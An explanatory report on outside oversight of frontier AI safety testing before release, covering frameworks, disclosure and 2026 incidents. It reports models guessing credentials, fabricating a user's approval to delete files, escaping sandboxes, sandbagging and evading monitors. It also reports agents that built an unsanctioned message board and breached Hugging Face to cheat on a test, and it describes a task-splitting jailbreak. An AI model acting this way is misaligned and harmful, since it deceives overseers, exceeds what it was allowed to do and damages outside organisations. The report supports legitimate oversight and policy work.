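# Outside Oversight of Frontier AI Safety Testing Before Release

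## How a frontier model is tested between training and release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff spend weeks on late-stage testing. They check whether the nearly finished model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it behaves as intended, and whether the filters around it work. The developer itself runs most of these tests and decides whether to release the model.

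The rules for that decision began as company policy. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Whether a threshold restricts release or development makes a large difference. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs security controls during development, but the full safeguards only have to be ready by deployment. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

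Lawmakers have since borrowed from these documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that used them as a foundation. Anthropic now keeps two frameworks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, is voluntary. Its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company assesses and mitigates the risks that the new laws cover.

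The public learns about these tests mainly from the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to summarise its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good example to follow through the testing sequence because it is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same model. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. The card is dated September 1, 2026, and the model's knowledge runs to June 2026, so the end of training, the testing and the release decision probably all happened within about three months.

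### Checkpoints and internal deployment

Testing starts before training ends. Developers save versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, which Anthropic calls snapshots. Anthropic evaluates several of these snapshots, then determines the model's risk level from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Other models do much of the transcript review. For example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated training transcripts for signs that the new model was reasoning about how a grader would score it.

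People also read transcripts, and fairly early in the run they noticed that some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and that the training process rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic built a separate test for this habit, in environments without the flaw. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess credentials in every trial, and in about 20% of them it attempted more serious hacks. An audit then found that around half of the computer-use training environments either rewarded hacking or left an accessible opening for it. Anthropic removed those environments from future runs but released Mythos 5.1 with the habit, which every other production Claude model in the test shared.

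In practice, an early warning roughly means that staff notice a dangerous behavior in mid-training and discuss it internally, and the public reads about it on release day. The internal record consists of training-run readouts, incident escalations and long discussions in the company's Slack channels.

A developer's staff usually use a new model for real work inside the company before the public gets it, a practice called internal deployment. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 extensively in research and engineering before release, and it treats this use as evidence. Its main reason for concluding that the model could not replace its researchers was that they had worked with it and found that it fell well short.

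Internal use also carries risk, since the model is acting on live code and infrastructure. An automated pipeline reviews the internal traffic afterwards and flags bad behaviour. It found rare cases, under 0.01% of monitored completions, in which the model got round a restriction. In one, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model fabricated a quotation in which the user gave it. Anthropic has also assessed a model's alignment before internal deployment at least once, as reported in its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

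Some models are never released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered Anthropic's disclosure in August of a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this model would be for internal use only. A rule that applies at release would not cover it. The public knows about the model from a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers all of its models.

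### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Most capability testing for catastrophic risk covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomy. In practice, autonomy mostly means the ability to automate AI research.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new ones. Specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody rated it the equal of a world-leading expert. In another exercise, biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan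 a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists'. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two automated virology tasks, on which Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2.

The cyber tests are closer to real attacks. In one, the model received 50 categories of known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser and had to turn one into a working exploit, with some of the browser's defences absent. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic still placed the model in the lower of two risk tiers because staff had not yet seen it develop novel offensive techniques.

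Anthropic tests autonomy internally with CoBench, which gives the model the company's codebase, logs and messages as they stood at a past moment and asks it to diagnose a real fault that engineers solved. METR, an outside evaluator, also tested the model on a small number of tasks. It had 10 business days of access through an API, the remote interface programmers use to send requests to a model. It otherwise relied on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It added that it had not set out to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

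None of these scores automatically determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which discusses the next model in the series, thezvi calls the threshold assessments "a function of vibes". By his account, staff gather a lot of data, the numbers go up a bit, and then someone judges whether the model has crossed the line. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but he objects that nobody outside can tell what result would have changed the answer, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic's own account partly supports him. The company dropped its older automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them. Its judgement now relies on how the model performs at work, so a regulator who received only the scores could not reconstruct the decision.

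### Tests of conduct and of safeguards

A model capable of harm may never attempt it, so developers also test how it behaves. Anthropic looked for lying, cheating on tasks, and attempts to leave the sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to confine a test. It generated tens of thousands of transcripts. Staff reviewed hundreds by hand, and other models reviewed most of the rest. Staff also examined the model's internal activity and gave it covert side tasks to see whether a monitor would catch it. In one setting, the monitor missed 22% of these tasks.

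Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox across more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This may be a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

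Safeguard tests examine the protections around the model, chiefly classifiers, which are separate systems that read requests and block dangerous ones. Anthropic brought in contractors to attack Fable 5.1. One of them, Trajectory Labs, worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests but never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, however, the testers got an exploit by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model do the dangerous part.

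### Why testers remove the safeguards

A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test, however much it knows. Developers therefore keep a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running influence campaigns, the finished model refused, so Anthropic had to measure its ability with the helpful-only version. For Mythos 5.1, the expert weapons exercises and several of the automated tests used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and the cyber tests ran with safeguards off. Testing a different version makes the results less accurate, because it doesn't quite match the released model. Anthropic suspected that the helpful-only version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the final model, and slightly lowered its confidence in its weapons assessment for that reason.

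The bigger drawback is the safety risk. In a cyber test of this kind, a very capable model runs without its protections and is told to break into something. If the sandbox has a hole, little else prevents the model from reaching outside systems, and in 2026 several models reached real companies' systems during tests. In its assessment of those incidents, Anthropic announced requirements that outside partners must meet before they run pre-release models without cyber safeguards.

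People are also a weak point. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors, vetted by outside vendors, used models without biological-weapons filters until April 2026. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging. These contractors were giving feedback on models, not running capability tests, but the hazard is the same: many people using a less restrained model, with no record that anyone could easily check later.

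### Review, decision and publication

Companies differ in who sees the test results internally. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind the thresholds, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, staff compiled a capability report for the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision. Under the current policy, Anthropic shares the passages redacted from its risk reports with an internal Stress-Testing Team, technical employees more broadly and some external reviewers, and asks the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, gets regular briefings. Since April 2026, it can also request an outside review of a risk report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The company makes the launch decision,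 with outside testers' findings as an input.

The system card is published with the model, after the decision to release it. Even a long card leaves things out. Before publishing the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment section with internal Slack discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate, but that staff had grouped one sandbox incident with two other worrying observations, which the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that outside partners had made those observations, that it needed third-party approval to describe them, and that neither was as concerning as the incident it did report. Other developers publish less. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi found that OpenAI's card for that model disclosed little compared with Anthropic's.

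Testers have little time at every stage. In early 2026, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days. Outside testers also may not get the final model. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

### Four kinds of outside involvement

Outside bodies already take some part in this sequence. Proposals to expand their role tend to treat four activities as one, although each requires different access and catches different problems.

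Testing a model means giving it tasks and scoring what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models using access that developers grant. Its American counterpart is CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre called CAISI until 2026. METR is the best-known independent tester of autonomy, and smaller organisations such as SecureBio (biology) and Gray Swan (attacks on safeguards) cover particular risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of this work happens through an API. API access lets a tester learn a good deal about the model but very little about the company's own sandboxes.

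Monitoring how tests are run means checking whether the sandbox is closed, who reads the logs, and whether anyone stops a run that goes wrong. No outside body has a general, standing right to do this. The Mythos 5.1 card contains a small example of why it matters. One of Anthropic's partners had set up a sandbox from which the model could send code to an outside compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic and the partner both regarded the case as minor, but when the partner searched its older records, it found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test.

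Auditors of an organisation check whether its systems and procedures work and whether its staff follow them. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with that law. Embedded assessments go deeper, because the evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first of these at Anthropic in March 2026, and later worked on a second with Redwood Research at OpenAI.

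Receiving reports requires the least access. An authority waits for the developer to report a critical safety incident, as a frontier AI law requires. This takes few resources and can work well for events that somebody has noticed. It would not have helped with Fable 5 and the compiler, at least until the partner went back through its records.

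## What outsiders can see while the tests are running

The public normally learns nothing about a late-stage test while it runs. A few evaluators and government testers get some access to the model in the days or weeks before release, because the developer invites them. Everyone else waits for the system card. California and the EU now require some reports, but those rules don't let officials watch a test in progress.

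| Stage | What the public learns | What selected outsiders learn | By law or by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and checkpoints | Usually nothing until release | Usually nothing | Choice |
| Internal deployment | Selected findings, later, in a system card or risk report | California receives summaries of the developer's risk assessments | Law for California's summaries, otherwise choice |
| Capability and conduct tests | Nothing while they run | Invited evaluators and government institutes query a near-final model, usually through an API | Choice |
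| Safeguard tests | Nothing while they run | Invited testers attack the protections, sometimes in an earlier configuration | Choice |
| Decision and release | The system card, with the developer's reasons | EU regulators receive a model report | Law sets a minimum, and the developer chooses the detail |
| Serious incident | Whatever the developer or the victim discloses | Authorities receive a report if the event fits the legal definition | Law for the report, otherwise choice |

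A model can lack a system card even on the day it is released. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the Thinking version of GPT-5.4, but OpenAI also released a Pro version without its own card.

### Disclosure during development

A developer can warn the public about a model before finishing it, as OpenAI did in August 2026. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. Staff had come to that view on August 7. OpenAI had also paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The Next Web (2026) reported the model's release, as GPT-6 Astra, on September 4, so a regulator who followed the news had about two and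 a half weeks' notice.

That is much better than nothing, but OpenAI chose the date and the contents. It published only after its models had breached the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company wrote that some Astra work met its new security requirements and that much of the rest remained paused. An outsider can't tell from this whether OpenAI had met the framework's condition for continuing.

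OpenAI also described a new monitoring system for training and testing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the company's safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is roughly the early warning a regulator would want, but OpenAI doesn't mention alerting anyone outside the company.

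### Access for invited testers

Developers' frameworks leave outside testing largely to the developers' discretion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises independent evaluation of a model's capabilities only if the company decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California and EU law, says only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for outside parties "where required or appropriate" and for a review of external evaluations "as appropriate". An analysis of that document, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Unless a law requires more, a company could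 follow its framework without inviting anyone outside to test a model.

The large developers invite outside evaluators in, on terms the developers mostly set. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. Those with more access worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and typically examined a model once, without following it through later updates. The paper concludes that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of any assessment that uses non-public information, and whether the results are published. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in wider access, but events in 2026 have largely supported the paper's findings.

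Outside testers may be unable to properly test the version of a model that is released. In April 2026, UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teaming had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the released version was safe.

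A developer can also refuse access altogether. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, although the two had worked together on earlier models. METR, an outside group that Anthropic had chosen, did test the model.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies give testers access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributed short testing windows and limited API access to testers' dependence on the companies.

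### Less time to test

Complaints about rushed testing go back to at least 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for staff but that it hadn't cut corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3, compared with months for GPT-4.

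OpenAI revised its framework the same month to allow itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to competitive pressure. The clause doesn't concern testing time. To use it, OpenAI must announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

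In the summer of 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single API connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap. Axios didn't say how many testers this affected, so it is hard to know how typical it was. The time METR gets has varied. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before release, and had four weeks for GPT-5 and ten business days for Mythos 5.1.

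How much a short window matters depends on what the tester is looking for. Two governments did early testing of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI spent about 10 hours attacking the safeguards by hand and found a universal jailbreak. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. CAISI tested the model on hard cyber tasks and saw it produce new findings after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes). A tester with three days and capped access might well find the jailbreak, but would probably miss what the model can do on a long run.

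### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The same model caused a public dispute over whether OpenAI had broken its own framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. But according to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, and could not rule it out because this was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. The model solved 12 of 15 scenarios in the most realistic test, which simulates attacks on a network, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

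For a model rated High in cyber capability, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against the model itself acting against its developer's wishes, as opposed to a malicious user. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment safeguards. It added that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction.

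The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported both sides five days after the release. Midas argued that OpenAI appeared to have skipped the misalignment safeguards, and that it should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which measure something related to the ability in question, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

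Anyone can check the argument about wording against the 2025 framework. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk, but the column of required safeguards mentions only large-scale internal deployment. A separate table, in the row for long-range autonomy, calls for a misalignment report if a model has High capability in any tracked area. It is unclear whether that applies to every High model or only to those that also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text, but Midas's reading fits it better.

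The factual argument is much harder to check because the published evidence is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISSI's long runs fit that description. Midas added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber scenarios. None of this evidence measures long-range autonomy as the framework defines it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for that.

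Apollo Research also tested the model, and its results make the proxy tests seem slightly less convincing. On short tasks in which Apollo told the model to sabotage another model, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do, like the one OpenAI made. Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities, though rates of covert deception were low overall.

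To settle the dispute, an outsider would have needed:

- **The extent of internal use.** How many staff used the model before release, since when, and with what permissions? The requirement depends on whether this deployment was "large-scale".
- **The proxy results.** OpenAI named one such test, TerminalBench, as an example. An outsider would need the full list, the scores, and the result that would have changed the company's mind.
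- **The Safety Advisory Group's file.** This would show what the group read, when it decided, and whether anyone disagreed.
- **The history of the wording.** OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the text was ambiguous. Drafts from 2025 could show what it originally meant, and internal messages could show whether it noticed the problem before or after it rated the model High.
- **The monitoring logs.** OpenAI cited its monitoring as a sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment, so it matters what the system covered and flagged.

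All of these are internal records. Under the framework, employees may request a summary of test results and of the group's recommendation, but outsiders have no such right. OpenAI doesn't say that any of the four outside testers assessed long-range autonomy. The California Attorney General's office, which enforces SB 53, would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, so the public could not learn whether anyone had asked for the records.

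Midas had a case largely because OpenAI had published the awkward note and admitted the limits of its monitoring. If the card had disclosed less, critics would have had less evidence. A similar complaint might be harder to bring now, because the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designates as its framework under the California law, covers models deployed outside the company but covers those used inside it only "in some cases".

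### Whether danger begins before release

Much of this matters more if a model can do significant harm before release. The standard argument that it can is METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025. METR grants that testing before release makes sense for products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm the public before it has any customers, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that. Someone could steal the model, or employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals its developer never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems, and this could happen during training.

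METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to forecast them before training. It also asks for better security and internal monitoring, published policies on how a company decides to scale up, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It still considers pre-release tests necessary, but insufficient.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, takes the opposing view that internal teams know their systems deeply, and that outside assessors can complement their work but not replace it. It doesn't argue that outsiders should wait until release, but that idea is built into the companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind requires a full assessment of critical capabilities before a new model's first external deployment. It makes safeguards against misuse a condition only for external deployment, though it does check earlier checkpoints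 and sets conditions for some high-risk internal uses. This is reasonable if the main danger is a malicious customer. Waiting also has practical advantages, since a finding about an early checkpoint may not hold for the next one and, as METR itself accepts, openness sometimes reduces security.

Events since then support METR's view of when the danger starts. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. A month later, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures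 of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, went further in a post that Axios quoted: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". But these cases all concern models misbehaving, so they don't show whether METR is right to worry about theft or misuse by staff.

Release isn't always a clear moment. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic did publish a system card for the model, but outside scrutiny that was due to begin at general release would never have happened.

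Evidence also supports the developers' claim to know their models best. OpenAI's staff noticed the failures of the long-running model and judged that Astra might be Critical, and no outsider was in a position to do either. But their knowledge had gaps. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training runs and other model activity involving tools. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI had given protection against blind spots as a reason to invite outside testers.

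Developers' expertise is a good reason for them to run the tests, but a poor reason for outsiders to wait until release. Outsiders who first look at release can't catch a failure that happens during training or internal use. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it also assessed whether modest further development could become dangerous before the next deployment, and wrote that developers would ideally do this themselves before or during training. But METR's access began only four weeks before release, too late to influence most of GPT-5's own development.

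## What happened when models broke out of tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This intrusion has the fullest public record of any that year, detailed enough to work out fairly precisely who knew what and when.

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents, so each copy could use tools and work through a long task by itself. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and relied on a sandbox to keep the models off the internet. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test and attacked it to cheat.

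A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the breakout, so a review required only before release would not have covered that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part.

### Six weeks of warnings inside OpenAI

The trouble started during training on May 8, two months before the attack, when an agent received a task that it could not complete without internet access and tried unsuccessfully to get out. Within days, agents were leaving notes for one another in a shared internal software store, and the notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had designed. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

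On June 26, agents took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic knocked the store offline late on July 4.

Staff responded more seriously on July 5, when they found that agents had compromised the store at administrator level. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6 and restarted the cyber tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on July 8.

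People at OpenAI had therefore seen agents reach the internet about 46 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face, and found a serious internal compromise six days before it. The people who responded on June 27 knew about the message board, but according to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know in early July that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

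OpenAI's staff fixed the flaw they found in July, but the agents got out again through a different one that nobody knew about. Restarting the tests two days after an administrator-level compromise still looks like a bad decision, and no outsider was in a position to question it.

### The attack and its discovery

Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from initial access to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

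Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions from July 9 to July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The earlier start may reflect the agents' preparations on other companies' services, which OpenAI says also began on July 9.

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own, told the FBI, and published a disclosure on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

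At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert because agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which it announced in August, would probably have called for a pause about five hours earlier.

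The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

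OpenAI connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. The activity that set off the alert was unrelated to the attack, so OpenAI could easily have taken longer to make the connection. It probably would have come out eventually, though, because Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

### What the public learned, and when

OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement, by Fortune's count. OpenAI was still cleaning up internally at the time. It stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that it had missed.

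OpenAI staff revealed in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5 that the activity had begun in May. OpenAI published its full technical report three weeks later, on the same day that METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation, whose scope OpenAI had limited. In Bloomberg, Metz and Stone led with the report's most damaging admission, that OpenAI had known since late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet.

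Officials who relied on public information would have learned on July 16 that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and on July 21 whose agents they were. The fullest account of the earlier warnings came more than a month later. All of these disclosures were voluntary. At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California governor's emergency services office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

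### The other intrusions

Other cases came to light over the following weeks, but they are much less well documented. The main source for several of them is ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), which carries an Associated Press account.

On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The portal held aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. The intrusion happened more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the Australian government had learned of the intrusion promptly, it would have known before anyone at Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were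 entering other organisations' systems.

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May while the security company Irregular was testing its cyber capabilities. Irregular had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Google disclosed the hacks in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Irregular was also running the test in which one of Meta's models reached the internet and hacked another company. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration". A spokesperson for Irregular attributed it to a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. An outside tester can thus create danger as well as guard against it, and one faulty setup can affect several developers at once. Each company disclosed its incident on its own schedule.

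Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. It found that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Its assessment doesn't cover a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

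OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Reuters first reported this in early September and said that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, only after others had reported it.

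Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It said the agents had accessed public information and that it had found no sign of a compromise. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models the next day.

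The table sets out the known dates for the main cases. The last column counts from the event to its publication.

| Event | Internal detection | Notice to victim | Notice to officials | Publication | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, May 26 | Around May 26 | Unknown | Unknown | August 5 in outline, August 26 in full | 71, then 92 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Alert on July 19, link to the attack on July 20 | July 20, after Hugging Face had found the attack itself | From OpenAI, unknown. Hugging Face told the FBI before July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | 5, then 10 |
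| OpenAI agent enters the Australian portal, June 18 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (the victim was a government) | By September 30 | 104 at most |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, spring | Before the press report, exact date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Early September, by Reuters | Unknown, roughly three months or more |
| Google's model hacks three companies, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a newspaper's inquiry | Three to five months |
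| Meta's model hacks a company, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Early August | Unknown |
| Anthropic's four incidents, dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | July 30 to September 9 | Unknown |

The only notice in the column for officials with even an approximate date came from a victim. The developers may well have told governments about some of these cases privately. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes an early September post on X in which OpenAI wrote that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on these issues. But the post doesn't show which agency heard about which incident, or how soon.

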